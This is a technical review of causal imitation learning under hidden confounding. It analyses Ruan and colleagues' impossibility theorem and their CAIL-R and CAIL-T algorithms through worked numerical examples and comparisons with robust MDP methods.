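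Ruan and colleagues complete the proof by induction, working backwards from the last step, which is the one-step case. They assume that the imitator falls short of the expert from every state at step t + 1. At step t, the imitator's immediate reward is lower than the expert's, by the one-step argument. It also reaches each of the better states less often, because the expert's probability of reaching s′ is the sum of P(a|s) T̃(s,a,s′) over all actions, while the imitator's is only the term for the action it picks. Its later return is also lower from whichever state it reaches, by assumption. All three differences lower the imitator's return, so it falls short at step t as well.

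This leaves a small gap, because the returns in the theorem are for tasks without a last step. A direct argument closes it. Suppose the imitator picks action a in state s. When this is also the expert's choice, both get the same reward and next state. When it is not, the imitator gets 0 and moves to the worst state, while the expert gets a reward and moves to a state that is no worse. On average, then, the imitator loses at least

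Σ P(b|s) R̃(s,b), summed over all actions b other than a

on this step alone. Let m be the smallest value of this sum over all states and actions, and let D be the imitator's smallest shortfall from any state. Then D ≥ m + γD, which gives D ≥ m/(1 − γ). Since m is positive, so is D.

If the two-action example repeats forever in a single state with γ = 0.9, then m = 0.15 and the shortfall is at least 1.5. The expert's return is 5.7 and the imitator's best possible return is 4.2, so the shortfall here is exactly 1.5.

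*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles endless tasks by using the same bounds in a worst-case Bellman equation. This equation defines the value of each state by its immediate reward and the values of the states that follow. The paper proves that the equation has exactly one solution and that this solution is a lower limit on what an agent can achieve.

The optimistic counterpart assigns the unsettled share of probability to the best next state and gives the unseen rewards their highest value, which yields an upper limit on the value of each state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) uses such limits to guide agents that then learn by trial and error, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) derives them for endless tasks. These methods estimate R̃ from recorded rewards, which an imitator does not have.

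### Why both kinds of confounding matter

Although the one-step proof uses only the confounded reward, a guarantee is sometimes possible over several steps when u does not affect the transitions. If the imitator knows T and has some knowledge of which states are rewarding, it can spend more time in good states than the expert did, which it cannot do in a one-step task. This may make up for what it loses by not seeing u.

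When transitions are confounded, the imitator cannot count on reaching the states it aims for. In the theorem's environment, any action that differs from the expert's hidden choice leads to the worst state. If only the transitions are confounded, the imitator may still miss its intended states, but each action earns its usual reward in whatever state the imitator reaches.

### What the theorem does not predict

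Although the theorem rules out a guarantee, the imitator may still do as well as the expert or better in its actual environment. In the clinic, for instance, an imitator that copies the recorded treatment ratio does better than the physician.

*Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) gives an example in which this happens over many steps. A physician sees a patient regularly, measures a hormone level and decides each time whether to give a drug. The decision also depends on the patient's mood and wealth, which affect the patient's health but do not appear in the hospital's database. In the simulation, the physician did worse than a policy that chose treatments at random. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which saw only the hormone level, ended up doing as well as random choice. If those algorithms had found the best policies available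 to them, a policy that copied the physician's recorded treatment frequencies would probably have beaten the physician too.

The theorem covers only policies that depend on the recorded state, so it does not apply to Zhang and Bareinboim's remedy. They let the agent see which action the physician is inclined to take before choosing its own, because that inclination carries information about the hidden variables. In the theorem's worst-case environment, an agent with this input could match the expert by following the inclination. But the expert would have to be present at every step, which defeats the purpose of most imitation learning.

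The worst-case environment is also extreme, because every departure from the expert's private choice must earn nothing and have the worst possible consequences. That is plausible for a driver steering into a gust on a narrow bridge, but much less so for one on an empty road who could equally well brake now or a second later. Ruling out environments this extreme may recover a guarantee, but the justification has to come from outside the demonstrations.

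Manski similarly argues that a planner who cannot prove which treatment is best can still choose one by the maximin rule, as long as nobody mistakes that rule for the optimal one. At the clinic, the rule selects treatment 1, because its lower limit is 30% and treatment 0's is zero. This choice protects against the possibility that treatment 0 is useless, but treatment 0 is in fact better.

### The test on random environments

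Ruan and colleagues also tested the theorem on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two states, two actions and a reward of 0 or 1. The expert saw the hidden variable and the imitator saw only the state. The imitator did worse than the expert in all 1,000. The shortfalls ranged up to roughly 4, and few were 0.5 or less.

This result is probably a consequence of how they measured the shortfall, so it is weak evidence that confounding nearly always hurts. They list the full probabilities for one of the environments and report that their own method falls 1.9019 short of the expert there. They do not state the discount factor, but if it is 0.9, the listed probabilities give the expert a return of about 4.06. In the worst environment that fits those probabilities, the best possible policy earns about 2.16, a shortfall of 1.90. This match suggests that they evaluated the imitators in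 worst-case environments built from the random data, as does their remark that the method learns from "constructed worst-case MDP instances".

If so, the theorem already implied that all 1,000 shortfalls would be positive. The test then confirms that the construction works numerically and shows how large the losses can be. In the listed environment, the best policy gets about half of the expert's return. Copying the expert's action frequencies would do slightly worse, with a shortfall of about 2.05, so the best policy recovers little of what the imitator loses by not seeing u.

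The test cannot show how often an imitator performs worse than the expert in an environment that was not chosen as the worst case. If the experts in the random environments had followed arbitrary rules, some would have used the hidden variable badly, like the physicians above, and performed worse than an imitator. Estimating how often that happens would require evaluating the imitators in the environments that generated the demonstrations, with experts of varying skill.

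## Matching when only the reward is confounded

If the hidden variable affects the expert's action and the reward but not the next state, then T̃ = T and only the rewards remain uncertain.

Ruan and colleagues' algorithm for this case, CAIL-R, differs from GAIL only in that it multiplies the discriminator's signal to the imitator by P(a|s), the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The theorem behind CAIL-R gives a guarantee under conditions that are hard to meet, but the algorithm optimises a different objective, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

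### From a lower bound to a game

The theorem compares the two returns in the worst environment that fits the demonstrations. As before, ρ(s) is the expert's discounted count of visits to s.

1. The expert's return is Σ ρ(s) P(a|s) R̃(s,a).
2. The imitator's return is Σ ρ_π(s,a) R(s,a). By Manski's lower bound, R(s,a) is at least P(a|s) R̃(s,a), so this return is at least Σ ρ_π(s,a) P(a|s) R̃(s,a).
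3. Subtracting the second from the first, the imitator's shortfall is at most Σ R̃(s,a) P(a|s) [ρ(s) − ρ_π(s,a)].
4. The imitator does not know R̃. It therefore assumes the least favourable function in its reward family and picks the policy that does best against it:

ν* = min over π, max over R̃ in the reward family, of Σ R̃(s,a) P(a|s) [ ρ(s) − ρ_π(s,a) ]

By Theorem 2 in the paper, if ν* is 0 or less and the family contains the true R̃, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. The converse also holds, although the theorem does not include it. If ν* is positive, every policy falls short of the expert in some environment that fits the data, because every pair is at its lower limit at once in the worst-case environment described earlier, where only the expert's private choice earns anything.

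In the horn example, the standard game gave a worst-case gap of 0, although the imitator lost half the expert's return. Each action has P(a|s) = 1/2 and a recorded reward of 1, so with the extra factor the weighted game gives a gap of 0.5, which equals the imitator's loss.

The theorem also requires the family to contain R̃, the average reward in the demonstrations, which depends on how the expert used u. Someone who knew that the reward in the coin example is a XOR u would still need to know how the expert chose a to work out that R̃ is 1 for both actions. Prior knowledge about a task is usually knowledge of what is worth achieving, and it may be of little help in determining R̃.

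### The weighted discriminator

To handle large environments, Ruan and colleagues let R̃ be any function of state and action and subtract a penalty modelled on the one in GAIL. The problem then becomes one of minimising ψ*, the convex conjugate of the penalty, evaluated at the difference between two weighted occupancies:

min over π of ψ*( P(a|s) ρ(s) − P(a|s) ρ_π(s,a) )

With the GAIL penalty, this turns into a game against a discriminator:

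min over π, max over D of { Σ P(a|s) ρ(s) log D(s,a) + Σ P(a|s) ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) }

The first sum is the same as in GAIL, since P(a|s) ρ(s) is the expert's occupancy. The second has the new weight, P(a|s). Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL. The discriminator's update weights each of the imitator's state-action pairs by P(a|s), and the policy update uses −P(a|s) log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward.

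The weights have to come from the demonstrations, for instance from a behavioural cloning model. The published pseudocode takes them as given.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is easy to find. The value D(s,a) appears in only two terms, P(a|s) [ρ(s) log D + ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ(s)/D = ρ_π(s,a)/(1 − D), so

D(s,a) = ρ(s) / ( ρ(s) + ρ_π(s,a) )

The factor P(a|s) has cancelled. In plain GAIL, the best discriminator compares how often the expert and the imitator visit the same pair. Here it compares the imitator's count for the pair with the expert's count for the whole state, so its output does not depend on which actions the expert prefers. Those preferences come back in through the imitator's reward, which at the best discriminator equals

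P(a|s) · log( 1 + ρ(s)/ρ_π(s,a) )

In the biased coin example, the expert chooses action 0 in 80% of the recordings. If the imitator copies these frequencies, plain GAIL gives both actions a reward of 0.69, so the imitator's policy stays the same. CAIL-R gives action 0 a reward of 0.65 and the other action 0.36, so the imitator shifts towards action 0 until the two rewards are equal, which happens when it takes action 0 about 94% of the time. It then earns 0.765 on average, compared with 0.68 for copying the expert and 0.8 for always taking action 0.

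The shift stops short of 100% because the logarithm grows without limit as the imitator's probability of taking an action approaches zero. The optimal CAIL-R policy therefore gives some probability to every action the expert takes in each state the expert visits. If the recorded state fully determines the expert's action, the weight is 1 for that action and 0 for all others, and CAIL-R is the same as GAIL, which loses nothing in that case.

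The theory assumes a finite set of actions. If a steering angle is divided into k bins that the expert uses equally often, each weight is 1/k, so the guaranteed reward in a state is at most 1/k of the best recorded average there. The guarantee therefore approaches zero as the bins get finer.

### When the gap can be zero or less

In plain GAIL, the imitator can close the gap by matching the expert's occupancy, but the weighted version has no such solution. Matching would require ρ_π(s,a) = ρ(s) for every action the expert takes, so the imitator would have to take each of those actions as often as the expert visits the state. With two such actions in every state, the imitator's counts would have to total at least 2/(1 − γ), but any policy's counts total 1/(1 − γ). Ruan and colleagues describe their objective as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two weighted occupancies, but these can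 never be equal because their totals differ.

If the reward family includes a positive constant and the expert varies its actions in every state, the imitator can't be guaranteed to match the expert. With a reward of c at every step, the expert's return is c/(1 − γ), while the imitator's guaranteed return is c Σ P(a|s) ρ_π(s,a), which is smaller. For example, if the expert never takes any one action more than 80% of the time in any state, ν* is at least 0.2c/(1 − γ).

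The same argument rules out many families that contain no constant reward. The gap is linear in R̃, so for any policy the gaps under R̃ and 1 − R̃ add up to the gap under a constant reward of 1, which is positive. At least one of the two gaps is therefore positive, so the imitator has no guarantee if the family contains both R̃ and 1 − R̃. A guarantee requires some knowledge of the reward's direction, for instance that keeping a safe distance never earns less than tailgating.

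To find out where a guarantee could come from, let g(s) = Σₐ P(a|s) R̃(s,a) be the expert's average reward in state s. The gap then splits into two sums:

Σₛ g(s) [ ρ(s) − ρ_π(s) ] + Σₛ ρ_π(s) [ g(s) − Σₐ π(a|s) P(a|s) R̃(s,a) ]

The second sum is what the imitator may lose within each state by not knowing u. It is never negative, because the imitator's guaranteed reward in a state is at most that of its best single action, while g(s) is the sum of the contributions of all actions. The gap can therefore be negative only if the first sum is negative enough to outweigh the second. This requires the imitator to spend more time than the expert in states where the expert earns a high reward.

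Matching the expert is most feasible if the expert navigates badly and one action earns nearly all the reward in each state. If one action earns all of it, the loss within states can be zero. Bareinboim and colleagues give a one-step driving example in which the driver takes action 1 in 90% of cases, and only action 1 leads to a reward, of size α. Without confounding, always taking action 1 beats the driver by 0.1α. If the reward may be confounded, always taking action 1 is only guaranteed to earn 0.9α, the same as the driver, so the imitator is guaranteed to match the driver but not to do better.

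For some reward families, one can test for a guarantee directly. Suppose R̃ is a weighted average of known functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, with unknown weights. Then ν* is 0 or less exactly when some policy satisfies

Σ P(a|s) ρ_π(s,a) φᵢ(s,a) ≥ Σ P(a|s) ρ(s) φᵢ(s,a) for every i

Both sides are linear in the occupancies, and so are the flow constraints, because T is known. The test is therefore a linear program, and it requires neither recorded rewards nor a discriminator. Bareinboim and colleagues reduce the corresponding problem without reward bounds to a matrix game, for which efficient algorithms exist.

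### A two-state example

Ruan and colleagues list the full probabilities of one small environment in which only the reward is confounded. It has two states and two actions. The figures below follow from their list:

| State | Action | P(a\|s) | Recorded average reward | Guaranteed reward | Chance that state 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.467 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.619 | 0.808 | 0.5002 | 0.483 |
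| 1 | 0 | 0.422 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.578 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.514 |

Almost all the reward comes from taking action 1 in state 0. A good policy therefore takes action 1 there and, once in state 1, returns to state 0 as fast as possible. Action 0 is the better way back, but the expert takes it only 42% of the time.

The simplest comparison uses long-run averages per step, which do not depend on the starting state. The expert leaves state 0 with probability 0.523 per step and returns from state 1 with probability 0.583, so it spends a fraction 0.583/(0.583 + 0.523) = 0.527 of its time in state 0. Its average reward is about 0.264. An imitator that plays action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1 leaves state 0 with probability 0.517 and returns with probability 0.678. It spends a fraction 0.567 of its time in state 0, and its guaranteed average reward is 0.567 × 0.5002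 plus a negligible amount from state 1, or about 0.284.

This policy therefore beats the expert by at least 7% in every environment with these probabilities and unconfounded transitions. It also beats the expert when returns are discounted by a factor of 0.9 instead of averaged over the long run. With the listed starting probabilities, its discounted return is at least 2.81, and the expert's is 2.63.

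So Theorem 2 can give a guarantee, but this one is fragile. It requires the imitator to know R̃, or at least to know that three of the four state-action pairs have average rewards near zero. No policy would have a guarantee if the recorded average reward were above about 0.10 for action 0 in state 0, or above about 0.07 for both actions in state 1.

The guaranteed reward can fall well short of the expert's even in an ordinary case, such as the random environment that Ruan and colleagues list for their impossibility test. If that environment's transitions were unconfounded, the highest guaranteed reward for any state and action would be 0.241, while the expert averages at least 0.381 in both states. Even an imitator that could choose its state freely would have no guarantee of matching the expert. Gaps of 0 or less are probably rare whenever several actions in a state earn a substantial reward.

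### What the trained version optimises

CAIL-R does not look for the policy that has the guarantee in the two-state example. One can compute the optimum of its adversarial objective there, assuming a perfect discriminator and long-run averages:

| Policy | Share of time in state 0 | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert's action frequencies | 0.527 | 0.163 |
| Optimum of the CAIL-R objective | 0.524 | 0.182 |
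| Action 1 in state 0, action 0 in state 1 | 0.567 | 0.284 |

The expert earns 0.264, so the CAIL-R optimum is not guaranteed to match it. In state 0, the optimum takes action 1 on 69% of visits, up from the expert's 62%, which helps. In state 1, it takes action 1 on 63% of visits, up from 58%, which slows the return to state 0. The weighting favours actions the expert takes often, and in state 1 the expert's more common action is the wrong one.

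The cause is the class of rewards the algorithm allows. Theorem 2 takes the maximum over a restricted family of rewards between 0 and 1, while the adversarial version takes it over all functions, with a penalty. This difference creates three problems, only one of which is easy to fix.

One problem is that the derivation in the paper's appendix substitutes log D for the reward. Log D is negative everywhere, but Manski's lower bound, in the form used here, needs rewards of at least 0. Suppose every step earns −1 whatever anybody does, and the expert takes some action 70% of the time. The formula would put R at −0.7 or higher, when it is −1. Using the penalty that Ho and Ermon designed for GAIL fixes this, because it allows any positive reward function. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, that penalty leads to the same weighted objective. Such rewards can exceed 1, but the lower bound doesn't use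 the upper limit.

The second problem is that the class of all positive functions includes positive constants and rewards that favour the wrong states. For this class, the unpenalised gap is always positive if the expert varies its actions in every state. A designer could restrict the discriminator to represent only plausible rewards, but the published algorithm does not.

The value of the adversarial game is a sum of logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is never positive, whatever the policy. The paper writes ν* for both this value and the gap in Theorem 2, so a reader could mistake a negative training objective for proof that the imitator matches the expert. Only the unpenalised gap, computed for a stated reward family, can prove this.

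The paper's abstract describes policies "guaranteed to achieve expert performance". When the reward is confounded, this guarantee holds for the solution of Theorem 2 if the gap is 0 or less, but not for CAIL-R in general. CAIL-R is better understood as a cautious heuristic that moves an imitator towards the expert's common actions, where the demonstrations give the most information about the reward. The biased coin example shows that this can help.

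### Tests in simulation

Ruan and colleagues tested CAIL-R on the two-state environment and on a driving task. On the first, they report that it did better than GAIL and behavioural cloning, neither of which matched the expert. They show these results only as a bar chart. The results don't conflict with the calculation above, because true rewards can be higher than their guaranteed minimum. The listed probabilities don't determine the true rewards, so one cannot recompute the bars without knowing which environment the imitators were run in.

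In the driving task, a vehicle learns to follow the car in front. The state contains the speeds of both cars and the distance between them, and the action is to accelerate or slow down. The expert also observes a variable hidden from the imitator, such as whether the road is slippery. The reward depends on this variable and combines several aims, including safety, comfort and efficiency. CAIL-R, GAIL and behavioural cloning all learn policies of the form π(a|s). CAIL-R and GAIL differ mainly in the weight P(a|s), so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the weighting.

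The paper reports that CAIL-R consistently outperformed the other two methods, and it plots average return over training, with means and standard deviations computed from 100 trajectories. The text gives no final returns, no comparison between CAIL-R and the expert on this task, and no measure of variation between training runs. It also does not state a reward family or compute the gap. The test therefore supports the claim that weighting can improve on GAIL but provides no evidence about the guarantee.

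Slippery roads are also an imperfect example of a variable that affects only the reward. Ice changes how far a car travels after the driver brakes, so it would normally affect the transitions too, and the impossibility theorem applies when both the reward and the transitions are confounded. Ice also tends to last for a whole drive, whereas the model draws a new u at every step. A simulation can leave out both effects, but a developer working with real traffic data would have to argue that they are small.

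Later work has mostly used other approaches, and the only published tests of CAIL-R seem to be the two in the original paper. Tagor and colleagues class the method among those suited only to short tasks with few variables, and they leave it out of their comparison of eight algorithms. They include an earlier causal version of GAIL, which has a similar training loop. Its success rate, relative to the expert's, fell from 85% in a medium-sized maze to 13% in a large one, because the agent rarely got far enough to learn the later parts of the route. CAIL-R also learns from its own runs and would probably have the same difficulty.

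The 2026 monograph by Bareinboim and colleagues has a section on inverse reinforcement learning with hidden confounders, but it covers only cases where the imitator's return is point-identified. Shao and colleagues also use stronger assumptions instead of bounds, and under those assumptions an episode's history helps identify the expert's policy.

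## Matching when only the transitions are confounded

If the hidden variable affects the expert's action and the next state but not the reward, then R̃ = R, but the imitator doesn't know how its own actions affect the next state. Ruan and colleagues' algorithm for this case, CAIL-T, trains the imitator in a model with the worst transitions consistent with the demonstrations. A policy that achieves the expert's return in that model achieves at least as much in the real environment. However, the model is often so pessimistic that no policy can achieve the expert's return in it.

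### The worst model that fits the recordings

By the bounds on transitions given earlier, a transition model fits the demonstrations exactly when it has the form

T(s,a,s′) = P(a|s) T̃(s,a,s′) + (1 − P(a|s)) q(s,a,s′)

where q can be any distribution over next states. It stands for the visits on which the expert would have chosen another action, about which the recordings are silent.

For a given policy and reward function, the imitator's lowest possible return is the minimum of Σ R(s,a) ρ_π(s,a) over all such T, where ρ_π must satisfy the flow equation under T. Ruan and colleagues compare this problem to the linear program for ordinary planning, but it is not linear in this form because the flow equation multiplies two unknowns, T and ρ_π. It becomes linear if one solves instead for the discounted frequency of each triple (s,a,s′), because T then drops out of the flow equation. *Balance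 Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses such triples for the same reason.

Theorem 3 in Ruan and colleagues' paper compares this worst case with the expert's return:

ν* = min over π, max over R in the reward family, max over T in the set, of Σ R(s,a) [ ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a; T) ]

If ν* is 0 or less and the family contains the true reward, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. The recordings contain the expert's occupancy, so there is no need to take a worst case over it. The condition on the family is also easier to meet than the one for CAIL-R, because the family has to contain the task's own reward function, which somebody who knows the task may be able to describe, rather than an average that depends on how the expert used u.

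Algorithm 3 in the appendix is a simple procedure for finding the worst transitions. It divides up the probabilities as the impossibility proof does, so that the imitator follows T̃ with probability P(a|s) and otherwise goes to the worst state.

Suppose the two possible next states are worth 0.8 and 0.2, and the expert takes action a 60% of the time. In the recordings, a leads to the better state with probability 0.7, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. In the worst case, the better state has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the worse one has probability 0.58, so the expected value falls to 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.452.

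For known state values the procedure is exact, because no other permitted allocation gives a lower result, although Ruan and colleagues call it a heuristic. But the state values depend on the transitions. In a small environment with a fixed reward, one can recompute values and transitions in turn until neither changes.

### The training loop

CAIL-T embeds this procedure in GAIL. Each round has four steps:

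1. Find the worst transitions for the current policy, with the discriminator's signal −log(1 − D) as the reward.
2. Generate the imitator's trajectories from that model.
3. Update the discriminator to separate these trajectories from the demonstrations.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

The worst state in step 1 is therefore the worst according to the discriminator, which has no information about the task. The best discriminator gives a pair the reward log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which is lowest where the imitator goes much more often than the expert. The model will therefore tend to send the imitator to states the expert rarely visited, whether or not they are bad. For example, the worst state could be a quiet road the driver seldom took instead of a ditch.

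As with CAIL-R, a negative training objective is no guarantee. Only the gap in Theorem 3, for a stated reward family, can provide one.

The procedure also depends on which states the designer lists. On the windy bridge from earlier, the expert never crashes, so the recordings contain only states on the road. A designer who takes the list from the recordings will get a "worst case" in which nobody crashes. If the designer adds the barrier to the list, the car hits it half the time in the worst-case model, which is what really happens.

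### A shorter horizon

In the worked example, the action's value exceeds that of the worst state by 0.42 under the recorded transitions, but by only 0.252 under the worst-case model. At each step, the model keeps only a fraction P(a|s), here 60%, of the future value above that of the worst state. After ten steps at 60%, about 0.6% of that excess value remains.

The effect is easiest to see when the worst state is a dead end without reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, show that planning for a fixed probability β of landing in such a state is the same as ordinary planning with the discount factor γ(1 − β). In CAIL-T's model, β is 1 − P(a|s), so the discount factor becomes γP(a|s). With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step is then worth:

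| How often the expert takes the imitator's action | Discount factor in the worst case | Value of the steady reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.99 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.891 | 9.2 |
| 60% | 0.594 | 2.5 |

If the expert departs from its usual action once in a hundred steps, the imitator's guarantee falls by half. In the bridge example, the discount factor γ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because the expert steers each way half the time. This gives the 4/3 steps on the road calculated earlier.

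Zhang, Shi and colleagues also tested shortened horizons on a simulated car race. Policies trained with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.925 (a β of about 5% and 3%, respectively) satisfied the safety constraints better than one trained with 0.95 when the car's power, inertia or brakes changed. But β is 50% when an expert has two roughly equal options, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether planning as pessimistically as CAIL-T does produces useful policies.

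### Robust Markov decision processes

Mixing known transitions with arbitrary ones is an established idea. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set of models, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021), the set consists of all mixtures that give weight 1 − β to a reference model and weight β to any other model. This form goes back to Peter Huber's work on contaminated data in the 1960s. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) motivates it with random disturbances, attacks and outliers that occur with small probability.

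For an imitator, β is 1 − P(a|s) rather than a parameter to tune. It varies with the state and action and is not necessarily small.

The connection makes several results available. Wang and Zou restate an earlier theorem that the policy and the transitions can be chosen in either order without changing the outcome. So if ν* is positive for a known reward, there is a single environment consistent with the recordings in which every policy falls short of the expert. They also give a version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Their update mixes the value of the state reached with the value of the worst of all states, in proportions 1 − β and β. The algorithm learns from one stream of experience and needs no explicit transition model.

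Assuming that the hidden variable could lead to the worst state anywhere is strong, since it allows a hidden gust of wind to move a car any distance. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restricts the worst case to neighbouring states and proves that the resulting recursion still has a unique solution. The same restriction would make CAIL-T less pessimistic, but the designer would need to know which states the hidden variable could lead to, and can't learn this from the demonstrations.

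### When expert and learner have different dynamics

To the imitator, confounded transitions look like a change of environment, because the recordings follow T̃ and its own actions follow T. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study such a change without hidden variables, for example when an autonomous car learns from recordings of a different car. Their learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did. They compare it with a learner whose demonstrations came from its own environment, and prove that

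difference in return ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the total absolute difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, at the state and action where this total is largest.

This bound is of little use when the confounder is hidden. Given the recordings, d can be as large as 2(1 − P(a|s)). In any state with two actions, the expert takes at least one of them no more than half the time, so d could be 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 90 R_max, although no return can exceed 10 R_max. The bound also compares the learner with one that has better demonstrations, not with the expert who saw u.

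Viano and colleagues also give a condition for the learner to match the expert's state visits exactly, which is that a system of linear equations must have a solution. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the solution may contain negative probabilities. Suppose that steering left keeps a car on the bridge 50% of the time and steering right keeps it there 60% of the time. To match an expert who always stays on the bridge, the learner would have to steer right with probability 5 and left with probability −4.

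Their robust method plans for every mixture of the learner's own transitions, with weight α, and any other transitions, with weight 1 − α. This is CAIL-T's set with α in place of P(a|s), but it is centred on the learner's environment, which the learner can access. CAIL-T has access only to the expert's side. To find the worst case, they add an opponent who, with probability 1 − α, replaces the learner's action with the worst one available. The opponent can't send the learner to a distant state, so this worst case is milder than the one in Algorithm 3.

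In their grid-world tests, with α between 0.8 and 0.95, the robust method did better than the standard one when the environments differed substantially and sometimes slightly worse when they were similar. They also construct an example in which the right α removes the loss completely. But their general bound is looser for the robust method than for the standard one, so the evidence for preferring the robust method comes from the example and the tests.

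Agrawal and colleagues work offline, as CAIL-T does. They assume that the transitions for each state and action may shift by at most ε in total variation (half the total absolute difference), and show that the occupancy of triples then shifts by at most ε/(1 − γ). *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026), a follow-up on pre-trained control models, gives a limit of γε/(1 − γ) for state occupancies alone. With γ = 0.99, both limits reach 1, the largest possible distance, when ε is about 1%.

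Their objective would also not detect the problem caused by a hidden confounder. It measures how far the learner's choices differ from the expert's recorded choices, in the states that the expert's policy would reach under shifted transitions. An imitator that copies P(a|s) perfectly has no error under any transitions, so it is ideal under this objective. But on the bridge, that imitator has a 50% chance of crashing at every step.

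### Which rewards allow a guarantee

Unlike in CAIL-R, constant rewards cause no gap here, because every policy earns the same under a constant reward, whatever the transitions. An imitator can also bring the gap to 0 for rewards that depend only on the action, such as the cost of the drugs a doctor prescribes. If the expert takes an action in 30% of its discounted steps, an imitator that takes it 30% of the time in every state earns as much from it. Matching the frequency of every action in this way closes the gap for all action-only rewards at once.

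Rewards that depend only on the state are the opposite case. Consider the environment in which any departure from the expert's private choice leads to the state where the expert's expected return is lowest. When the imitator happens to make the expert's choice, it transitions as the expert does. Otherwise, it reaches a state no better than the one the expert would have reached, with no extra reward to compensate, because both earn the same in the same state. No policy can therefore beat the expert in this environment, and the imitator does worse if, in a state it visits, at least two of the expert's actions sometimes lead to something better than the worst state. This argument follows from the bounds, but Ruan and colleagues do not make it. It makes Viano and colleagues' recommendation of state-only rewards when dynamics differ awkward, although their reason, that the right action depends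 on the dynamics, is sensible.

A guarantee of doing better than the expert is possible only if the imitator can collect more immediate reward, by taking better-paid actions, than it stands to lose later. The two-state environment from the discussion of CAIL-R gives an example, since its recorded probabilities could equally come from an environment where only the transitions are confounded. Suppose the imitator knows the reward function. If it always takes action 1 in state 0, it earns 0.808 per visit there, compared with the expert's 0.500. But in the worst case its chance of being in state 0 at the next step is only about 0.30, from either state. The expert's chance is 0.48 from state 0 and 0.58 from state 1. The returns, calculated from the listed probabilities, are:

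| Discount factor | Expert's return | Imitator's guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| 0.99 | 26.4 | 24.2 |

The guarantee disappears at a discount factor of about 0.87, where later losses outweigh the immediate gain. When the reward was confounded instead of the transitions, the imitator was guaranteed 2.81 at a discount factor of 0.9. The best action in state 1 also changes. Action 0 leads back faster in the recordings, but action 1 is slightly better in the worst case because the expert takes it more often.

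The condition is harder to meet when the imitator knows less about the reward. If the family contains both R and 1 − R, the gaps for these two rewards add up to zero under any single transition model. A guarantee then requires the imitator's return to equal the expert's in every model that fits the recordings, which is true for action-only rewards but rarely otherwise. For GAIL's unrestricted family, ν* is 0 when the recorded state determines the expert's action. P(a|s) is then 1 for that action, so the worst-case model agrees with the recordings and plain matching works.

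### The treatment experiment

Ruan and colleagues tested CAIL-T on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records with measurements over time such as heart rate and oxygen saturation. The state summarises the patient's health, including whether the heart rate has been high for a long time. The action is whether to give a medicine. The reward is meant to capture what the doctor wanted, such as keeping the patient alive. They say that the database masks or fails to properly record some information, such as the patient's socioeconomic status and the caregiver's experience. They assume that the hidden variable affects the treatment and the patient's next state.

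The paper reports that CAIL-T did best and that behavioural cloning and the standard inverse reinforcement learning baseline failed to match the doctors. It shows the expected returns in a bar chart but doesn't give numerical values in the text.

No patient was treated by these policies, so the returns come from a simulation, and the paper does not explain how the simulator works. This omission matters because the recorded data alone can't show whether the returns are right. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues point out that methods for evaluating a policy from recorded decisions usually assume that the decisions depended only on recorded features. Bareinboim (2024) notes that when a hidden variable affects both the action and what follows, offline data generally do not determine the policy's value.

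A simulator therefore needs a rule for how patients would have responded to the treatment they did not get. If it uses the recorded transitions T̃, it removes the confounding, and a well-trained GAIL should match the doctors. If it uses the worst-case transitions, CAIL-T is tested in the same model it was trained on. If its designer invents a hidden variable, the result depends on how that variable is defined. Unless we know which of these Ruan and colleagues chose, we can't treat the chart as evidence about patients.

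The example also fits the theory poorly. Socioeconomic status doesn't change from hour to hour, but the model draws a new u at every step. If death counts as a state, the reward for keeping the patient alive is state-only. For such a reward, CAIL-T can't guarantee more than the doctors' return and will usually guarantee less. If survival is instead part of the reward and the hidden variable affects it, both the reward and the transitions are confounded, and the impossibility theorem applies.

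Even a sound guarantee would hold only in the environment where the recordings were made. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a policy that is moved to a hospital whose devices are calibrated differently. CAIL-T's set covers what the recordings leave uncertain about the original environment, but not how a new environment differs from it.

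### When practice makes the model unnecessary

An imitator that can practise in the real environment doesn't need a worst-case model, because its trajectories follow T. This removes the maximum over T from Theorem 3, so the gap cannot grow. Plain GAIL and the newer algorithms that Tagor and colleagues propose both learn from transitions the imitator collects itself.

A simulator counts as practice only if it reproduces the effects of the hidden variable, as a physics simulator with realistic wind would. A neural network fitted to the demonstrations learns T̃ instead, so it would predict that steering either way on the bridge is safe.

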